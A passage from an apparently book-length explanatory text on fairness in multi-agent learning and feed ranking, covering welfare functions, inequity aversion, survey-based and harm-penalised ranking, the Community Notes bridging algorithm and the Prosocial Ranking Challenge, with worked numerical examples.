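| Take turns | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 15 |
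| Toss a coin once, then take turns | 10 | 10 |

Tossing a coin for each chore gives each agent an expected burden of 10, which looks fair, but half the time one agent does both chores and bears 20.

The two columns break different conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. Taking turns and tossing a coin each time give both agents an expected cost of 10, so each agent is indifferent between them. The last column violates condition 3 because it scores them 10 and 15. The middle column violates condition 2. If there were only one chore, giving it to either agent would score 10, but tossing a coin to decide who does it would score 5, which isn't the average of 10 and 10. Diamond wanted to give the coin toss this kind of credit in the medicine case.

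Hall and colleagues showed the practical effects of this choice by simulating an operator that divides spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week. Policies that equalised the expected benefits did well in a typical week but left a large gap between the two areas when demand in the city was high every day. A policy that equalised the actual benefits used the record of past days to compensate whichever area had fallen behind.

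Papers on fair learning do not always separate the welfare of expected returns from expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues argue that fairness requires the welfare of expected returns, but they prove that the method with running totals maximises expected welfare.

### Agents that dislike inequality

Instead of giving the group a new score, a designer can make each agent dislike inequality. Edward Hughes and colleagues did this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Agents earn rewards at different moments, so the method compares smoothed rewards:

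eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly past rewards fade. At each step, agent i then learns from

rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. The first penalty, with strength α, applies when others are ahead and resembles envy. The second, with strength β, applies when the agent itself is ahead and resembles guilt.

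In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent facing a cooperator gets 5 − 5β for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Cooperating is therefore better when β exceeds 0.4, so guilt can keep two agents cooperating once they have started. An agent facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and −5α for cooperating, so it still defects, and envy makes it harder to cooperate first.

The method assumes that agents who behave equally well earn the same reward, and it can backfire when such agents earn different rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both stay silent, the first offender gets 1 year and the repeat offender gets 6. If only the repeat offender confesses, they get 3 and 5 years respectively.

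Confessing saves the repeat offender one year and narrows the gap between the sentences from five years to two. With envy of strength α, the advantage of confessing grows from 1 to 1 + 3α. The calculation is the same if the other prisoner confesses. An aversion to inequality therefore gives the disadvantaged agent a stronger reason to defect.

Demir and colleagues instead compare how well each agent does within its own range, from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. When both stay silent, each is at 0.67, so neither has anything to envy. If only one confesses, that agent is at 1 and receives the guilt penalty, while the other is at 0. In games that unfold over time, the method estimates each agent's range from its highest and lowest smoothed rewards so far. Agents of unequal ability learned to cooperate faster this way than with the existing methods.

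Rescaling has its own problems. An agent that has 8 of the 10 apples it could get counts as doing better than one with 70 out of 100, so the method ignores the first agent's disadvantage in being limited to 10. Rescaling can also make a ranking depend on options that nobody chooses. Hall and colleagues give an example in which two plans have costs of (2, 4) and (4, 2), and a third has (3, 3). Dividing each person's cost by that person's range makes the first two plans tie. If the third plan's costs change to (1, 8), the first plan wins, although the first two plans haven't changed. Someone who wanted the first plan could therefore make it win by proposing a bad third plan.

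### Fair objectives in shared orchards

Several experiments have compared fair objectives with the sum in the orchard games described earlier. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give each agent the goal

log Vᵢ + α × (the sum of log Vⱼ over the other agents),

where V is an agent's expected return and α is now the degree of altruism. When α is 1, every agent maximises the sum of all the logarithms. This gives the same ranking as the product, so it amounts to Nash welfare.

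Taking logarithms of rewards reduces the altruism needed for cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5 and the cooperator 1. With plain rewards, an agent must value the other's reward at least as much as its own for cooperating with a cooperator to be as good as defecting. With logarithms, it only needs to give the other's log reward log(5/3)/log(3), or about 0.46, times the weight of its own, because the partner's drop from 3 to 1 is larger on a log scale than the defector's gain from 3 to 5.

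Xu and colleagues tested this in Clean Up with seven agents. Agents trained on Nash welfare collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly, while those trained on the sum collected about 40. Two of the agents trained on the sum did all the harvesting while the others cleaned the river or did nothing, and the Gini index was close to 0.8.

The agents trained on the sum got the lower total, so they hadn't maximised it, and their result doesn't show that the sum is the wrong goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that rewards earned by others, often unrelated to an agent's own actions, drowned out its learning signal. Their fair method reduces this interference by dividing each agent's part of the signal by that agent's expected return. Their best results came with α at 0.7, where agents give their own returns extra weight. The sum's poor result conflicts with the experiment by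 Willis and colleagues, in which seven agents trained on the summed reward did learn to cooperate in Clean Up. Xu and colleagues have not proved that their method settles on a stable solution, and they acknowledge that apples were too plentiful for a severe test.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with two agents. Agents trained to maximize the sum of rewards earned a lower sum than agents with the researchers' mixture of altruism and fairness. In a hard version of Clean Up, the total per step was 0.31 with the mixture, 0.18 with the sum, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfish agents. Both agents cleaned the river in nine of ten runs with the mixture, two of ten with inequity aversion and none with the sum. The mixture also gave the highest total in Harvest, although the researchers used only one random seed there.

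A third approach multiplies the total by an equality score, which is 1 minus the Gini index. For two agents, this product equals 1.5 times the lower reward plus 0.5 times the higher one, so it is a generalised Gini function with weights in the ratio 3:1. For five agents, the weights are in the ratio 9:7:5:3:1, so an apple for the poorest agent counts nine times as much as one for the richest.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* tested this product with five agents in Harvest. The researchers scored whole episodes, trained a model to predict which of two episodes had the better score, and used its predictions to reward individual actions. They tried two versions of the model. When they scored only the total, equality steadily declined with one version. When they scored the product, the agents overharvested even more at first, but equality eventually stayed high with both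 versions, with no loss in the total. The researchers tested a single game with five runs per setting and call the result a proof of concept.

These orchard experiments suggest that a fair objective can be easier to learn from than the total, and that fairness needn't lower the total much when a group is far from its best total. They don't show how much a group that already maximises the sum would lose. The bar problem is a clearer case of conflict between fairness and the total, because the highest total there leaves most agents with almost nothing.

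### What another rule can't repair

A fairer way of combining clicks still optimises clicks. Take two users of the scrolling app described earlier, one with the feed that finds more good posts and the other with the original. A company that wants to equalise their viewing time could make the second user's feed harder to put down:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | (9, 6) | (9, 9) |
| Sum of minutes | 15 | 18 |
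| Lowest | 6 | 9 |
| Product | 54 | 81 |
| Gini, with 2/3 and 1/3 | 7 | 9 |
| Net benefits | (7, 4) | (7, 1) |

The change is an improvement under all four rules, although it takes away most of the second user's benefit and makes the users less equal in the respect that matters.

Hall and colleagues say that such stand-ins should rank outcomes in the same order as people's true costs or benefits. Some measurement errors can change the ranking by sum but not the ranking by Nash welfare. For example, the Nash ranking stays the same if one user clicks three times as often as another for the same enjoyment. But any rule that favors higher numbers fails when the measure rises as a person's benefit falls.

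Making a welfare function fair between users also does not protect anything that their rewards leave out. In the earlier example of four users whose opinions drifted apart, the slanted feed raised every user's clicks by the same amount, so maximin, Nash and Gini welfare all rise, as the sum does.

Replacing the sum with another welfare function does not help people who are left out of the count. In the earlier example, five fishers hand the lake on to five newcomers. Whether the first five empty it or leave half the stock, they all get equal shares, so all four rules favour emptying the lake if only those five count. All four, including the sum, favour leaving half the stock if the newcomers count too.

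## Ranking objectives other than summed engagement

Researchers and companies have tried changing what a ranking rewards, as well as how it combines users' scores. A platform can replace clicks with a better measure of what each user values, subtract a penalty for harm to the group, or favour material that opposing sides both approve of.

### Asking people what they want to see

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the workshop mentioned earlier, at which five of seven platforms said they already ranked posts partly by survey answers. A typical question is whether a post was worth the user's time. Only a small sample of users sees the question, so the platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would answer. At one platform, the predictions correlated with the real answers at about 0.2, so they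 explained only about 4 per cent of the variation.

Survey wording also matters. People rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term user retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

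Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that ranks short videos partly using a survey about how well each video matches the viewer's interests. Videos with a high predicted rating get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

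In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried a different question at the same company, asking users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one shown. Their ranking adds a fixed bonus α to a video's score if p, the predicted probability of a positive answer, is above 0.76, and subtracts β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38. For example, with made-up values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a video with a score of 1.00 and p = 0.30 drops to 0.96, while one with a score of 0.90 and p = 0.80 rises to 1.00 and overtakes it.

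In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large (0.026). Reported content fell by 1.36 per cent and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent, which were much clearer effects. Two weeks is too short to measure long-term satisfaction, and the abstract of the published version of *Retentive Relevance* mentions only "short-horizon retention".

Bakhshi and colleagues also tested which survey answers help predict whether a person returns the next day. Answers to the question about returning raised prediction accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent, while answers about interests and time well spent made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Meta's claim that matching interests improves retention, although a ranking could bring people back over months even if single answers do little to predict next-day returns.

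People can also intend to return to a platform without benefiting from it. The students described earlier who would have paid for TikTok to disappear might still have said they were very likely to open it again, because their friends were there.

Another approach lets people state their values directly. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes Kolluri and colleagues' tool for re-ranking feeds by 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. Few people may use such a tool, since Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts.

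Each of these measures is one user's score for one post, so the total remains separable. It still leaves out harm to other people, such as the targets of the hostile tweets that some participants in Milli and colleagues' study wanted to see.

### Subtracting a harm to the group

To include such harm, a platform can score each post p for user u as

S(u, p) = E(u, p) − λ × H(p),

where E is predicted engagement, H is the harm the post does to some shared good, and λ sets how much that harm counts. In the earlier example with Twitter's 2023 weights, a friendly post scored 0.077 and a provocative one 0.118. If H is 0 for the friendly post and 0.5 for the provocative one, the friendly post ranks higher once λ exceeds 0.082.

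H is difficult to measure. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* uses a political science scale of eight anti-democratic attitudes, the same eight that Piccardi and colleagues later looked for in posts on X. Two researchers rated each of 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on how strongly it would promote each attitude, so a post's total can range from 8 to 24. The researchers call a ranking built on a scale like this a societal objective function.

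They tested it on 1,380 American partisans, most of whom read 60 of the posts on a mock website. The table shows how much colder or warmer people felt towards the other party afterwards, in degrees on the feeling thermometer, compared with people whose feed put the most popular posts first. Negative numbers mean less hostility.

| Feed | Difference in hostility |
|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | −4.97 |
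| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.48 |
| High-scoring posts behind a warning | −3.21 (not significant) |
| Equal balance of liberal and conservative posts | −0.95 (not significant) |
| Chronological | −4.82 |
| No feed at all | −8.07 |

Moving the high-scoring posts down reduced hostility, but so did a plain chronological feed, and reading nothing reduced it most. The experiment therefore supports dropping the popularity ranking more than it supports this particular replacement for it. The P values for the two successful re-rankings, 0.02 and 0.04, also appear to be uncorrected for the 21 comparisons between feeds. A second experiment with 558 people eases this concern. GPT-4 rated the posts this time, and moving the high-scoring ones down reduced hostility by a similar amount.

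The re-ranked feed ignored engagement altogether, so neither experiment tested moderate values of λ. Participants also read for only about seven minutes. Piccardi and colleagues found a smaller effect, about two degrees, on people's real feeds.

H represents harm to society but depends only on the post, so a platform can easily subtract it when ranking each user's feed without considering other users' feeds. Because H doesn't vary with the population, it is a rough proxy for polarisation, which the same post may increase in one population and reduce in another.

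### When one user's best match costs another user theirs

Ranking objectives sometimes neglect the supply of material. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) give an example with six users and three channels. A channel closes if fewer than two users watch it in a period. The channels are at 0, 2 and 4 on a line that represents their topics, and each user's reward is 2 minus the distance to the channel they watch. Users 1 and 2 are at 0, user 3 at 0.9, user 4 at 2, user 5 at 2.9 and user 6 at 4.

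If the platform always recommends the nearest channel, the last channel has only user 6 and closes. User 6 then has to watch the middle channel, which is worth nothing to them. The platform could instead send user 5 to the last channel and user 3 to the middle one, so that each of the three channels keeps two viewers.

| User | Nearest channel, first period | Nearest channel, later periods | Planned, every period |
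|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 (each) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

The plan is worse over one period but better over two or more (19.6 against 18.4 after two). Users 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 a period, and user 6 gains 2.

Mladenov and colleagues reach this result by maximising the sum of users' own rewards over the long run, taking channel closures into account. They add no term for diversity or for the channels' welfare. The failure came from maximising each user's reward separately, as though one person's viewing had no effect on what others could watch. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly argue that pursuing fairness to creators over time can improve a platform's overall performance because fewer creators leave.

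Maximizing total reward can still greatly reduce one user's reward. In another of Mladenov and colleagues' examples, nine users each get 0.1 from a channel that needs a tenth viewer. Sending a tenth user there cuts that user's reward from 1.4 to 0.6 but raises the total from 5.4 to 5.5. If a platform finds this unacceptable, the researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for the largest individual loss.

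In simulations where some topics were much more popular than others, planning kept an average of 42 channels open, compared with 34 when every user got their best match. Users did better on average, although some of the best-served users did worse. The model assumes that the platform knows every user's tastes and when each channel would close, and that channels never change what they make.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

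Bridging-based ranking ranks material higher when people who usually disagree with each other like it. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections or context to posts. Other users rate each note, and the ratings determine whether everyone sees it.

The algorithm, which Twitter published in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

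Here μ is a constant for how readily people rate notes helpful in general. The rater term iᵤ is high for someone who rates almost every note helpful. The note term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last part multiplies the rater's viewpoint fᵤ by the note's viewpoint fₙ, so it raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

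The program adjusts all of these numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, without being told who is on the left or right. Raters who often agree end up with similar viewpoints. X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

Suppose 160 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 40 have a viewpoint of −1. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.2, and all the rater terms are zero.

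| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 95% | 75% |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 15% | 75% |
| Approval among all 200 raters | 79% | 75% |
| Note term | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.40 | 0 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Shown |

The prediction for note A must be 0.95 in one camp and 0.15 in the other, so 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.95 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.15. Solving these gives iₙ = 0.35 and fₙ = 0.40. Note A would win a simple vote, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to the larger camp's viewpoint and shows note B instead.

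The real program also penalises large fitted values, so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as 0.15 for rater and note terms and 0.03 for viewpoints. So when either the note term or viewpoints could explain a note's popularity, the fit tends to attribute it to viewpoints. If the penalty is applied once per rating and the raters' values stay fixed, the note terms in the example fall to about 0.29 and 0.45, and X still shows only note B.

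Adding the two equations for note A cancels the viewpoint terms, so the average of the two camps' approval rates is μ + iₙ. The note term is therefore still based on an average, but one that weights camps equally rather than people, as a vote would. Maximin would be stricter because it would score a note by the approval rate of the camp that likes it less.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold as requiring sufficiently high predicted ratings from both camps. In the example without the penalty, full approval in one camp and 20 per cent in the other would just meet the threshold. With the penalty and two camps of equal size, the second camp's approval would need to be about a third.

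### Evidence and delay

Cunningham and colleagues report that when Twitter's researchers tested the algorithm's choices in 2022, readers rated the notes it selected as more helpful, and those notes did more to correct false beliefs. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 also found that comments that drew a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality. This correlation doesn't show that ranking by mixed approval would improve the comments people write.

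Outsiders can check the system because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the official status of 99.7 per cent of notes.

Coverage and speed are harder problems. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that X withholds every note with a score below 0.4, so readers don't see a correct note if it divides the two camps. A note must also wait for enough raters from both camps while the post keeps spreading. If half of a post's remaining audience sees it every six hours, a note that appears after 18 hours reaches only one viewer in eight.

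Some of X's later additions lengthen that wait. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X now holds provisionally helpful notes to collect more ratings, and also looks for groups of raters who act together. X still uses a single number to represent the viewpoint of each person and note, although *Two Fault Lines* reports that the company expects to use more numbers as the data grow.

### Five rankings in one trial

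Community Notes selects which corrections to show, but a feed has to rank millions of posts that may have few or no ratings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the trial by Stray and colleagues mentioned earlier, tested bridging and related ideas on real feeds. The researchers chose three of the five rankings through a peer-reviewed competition and added two simpler ones. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts on Facebook, Reddit and X and rearranged, replaced or added to them. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

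| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
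| Add News | Added articles from 95 credible sources across the spectrum | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, averaging the 0.027 standard deviations reported earlier. The trial can't reliably rank the five. The two versions of Uprank Bridging, whose only difference is how they treat toxic posts, did not differ significantly in their effects on polarisation.

Diverse Approval is the objective most similar to Community Notes, and its result is discouraging for applying the idea to feeds. But it used a language model to guess what average Republicans and Democrats would think, whereas Community Notes relies on actual approval from people with opposing rating records.

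The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three: polarisation, time spent and users' experience. News knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not detectably change. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, but Diverse Approval significantly reduced use there.

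People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline, perhaps because they showed unfamiliar sources instead of accounts people had chosen to follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

### Who chooses the goal

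Someone has to define social harm before a ranking system can penalize it. On the scale of anti-democratic attitudes, a post gets the top score for partisan animosity if it combines name-calling with emotion or exaggeration. Both an angry post about a real abuse of power and a baseless smear could meet that description. The researchers chose the scale because political scientists had already tested it, but it was designed to measure people's attitudes, so they had to adapt it to score posts.

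Companies keep this power when they use surveys. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked the question "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

Users may not notice such choices. On the mock website, warnings made people feel that the platform threatened free speech, while silently moving or replacing the same posts did not. That doesn't mean people would agree to the change if they knew about it. Publishing the formula and the value of λ would at least let outsiders debate them, as they can with Community Notes.

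### Bland posts and small minorities

A ranking that looks for common ground may favour harmless posts over important ones. Stray and colleagues say they want conflict to become more constructive, not to disappear, but Diverse Approval could only promote political posts that both parties were likely to enjoy. Seeking agreement need not make content dull, though. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that readers also considered the re-ranked comments more interesting.

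Community Notes protects the smaller of two camps, as note B shows, but not a minority that belongs to neither. Suppose a note corrects a false rumour about a small religious group. All ten raters from the group find it helpful, but only 30 per cent of the other 190 do, with the same share in each political camp. If the ten have a viewpoint of zero and the camps are equal in size, the note term is 0.335 − 0.2 = 0.135, and the note stays hidden. Because the algorithm uses only one number for viewpoint, it can represent the division between the camps but not the one between this group and everyone else.

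### Manipulation and lost revenue

Agreement between opposing camps is harder to fake than popularity, because a thousand supporters from one camp add little to a note's score. But people could build rating records on both sides and then approve the same note, so X looks for coordinated raters. Random surveys are harder to exploit than likes or reports, since nobody can volunteer to answer. A penalty based on the wording of posts is easier to evade, because people can reword their posts.

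Platforms may fear losing money more than being manipulated. Abandoning engagement entirely is expensive. In the 2020 trial of chronological feeds described earlier, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Smaller changes can reduce engagement only slightly, or even increase it in the long run, but a company may stop the test too soon to find out. Three weeks after YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had more than recovered. When Facebook removed several quality measures from some users' rankings, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

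Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. On that schedule, YouTube would probably have rejected a change that later increased viewing. Companies also choose which of their successes to publish, so the results from Meta may be better than those of a typical attempt.

### Users who change the ranking themselves

Users can sometimes improve one another's recommendations without any change to the objective. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which people deliberately like or watch material they think an algorithm suppresses. In its survey of 100 users, 32 had tried to influence what other people saw.

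Their model concerns recommenders that learn broad patterns of taste from incomplete data and lose the weaker ones. In a simplified version, six readers each rate a bestseller 1, and two others each rate a niche book 1. A pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 2.45 for the bestseller and 1.41 for the niche book. If the recommender loses every pattern weaker than 1.5, it recommends the bestseller to all eight readers.

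Now one of the six readers also rates the niche book 0.8. The two patterns overlap slightly, and their strengths (the singular values of the ratings table) become 2.49 and 1.57. The recommender keeps both patterns, so the two niche readers get the book they wanted. The reader who helped them still gets the bestseller, because its score of 1 is higher than the niche book's 0.8. If that reader had exaggerated more, the recommender might have wrongly classified them as a fan of the niche book.

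Fedorova and colleagues found a similar effect with data from the book site Goodreads. They simulated a campaign in which 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books supported ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations to the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with little loss of accuracy overall.

The platform can gain too, even when the campaigners mean to protest, because they create extra engagement and the recommendations improve. The method works only if enough people make an effort on behalf of strangers, and it can also serve bad causes. Fedorova and colleagues note that bots and coordinated negative reviews could affect other people's recommendations in the same way.
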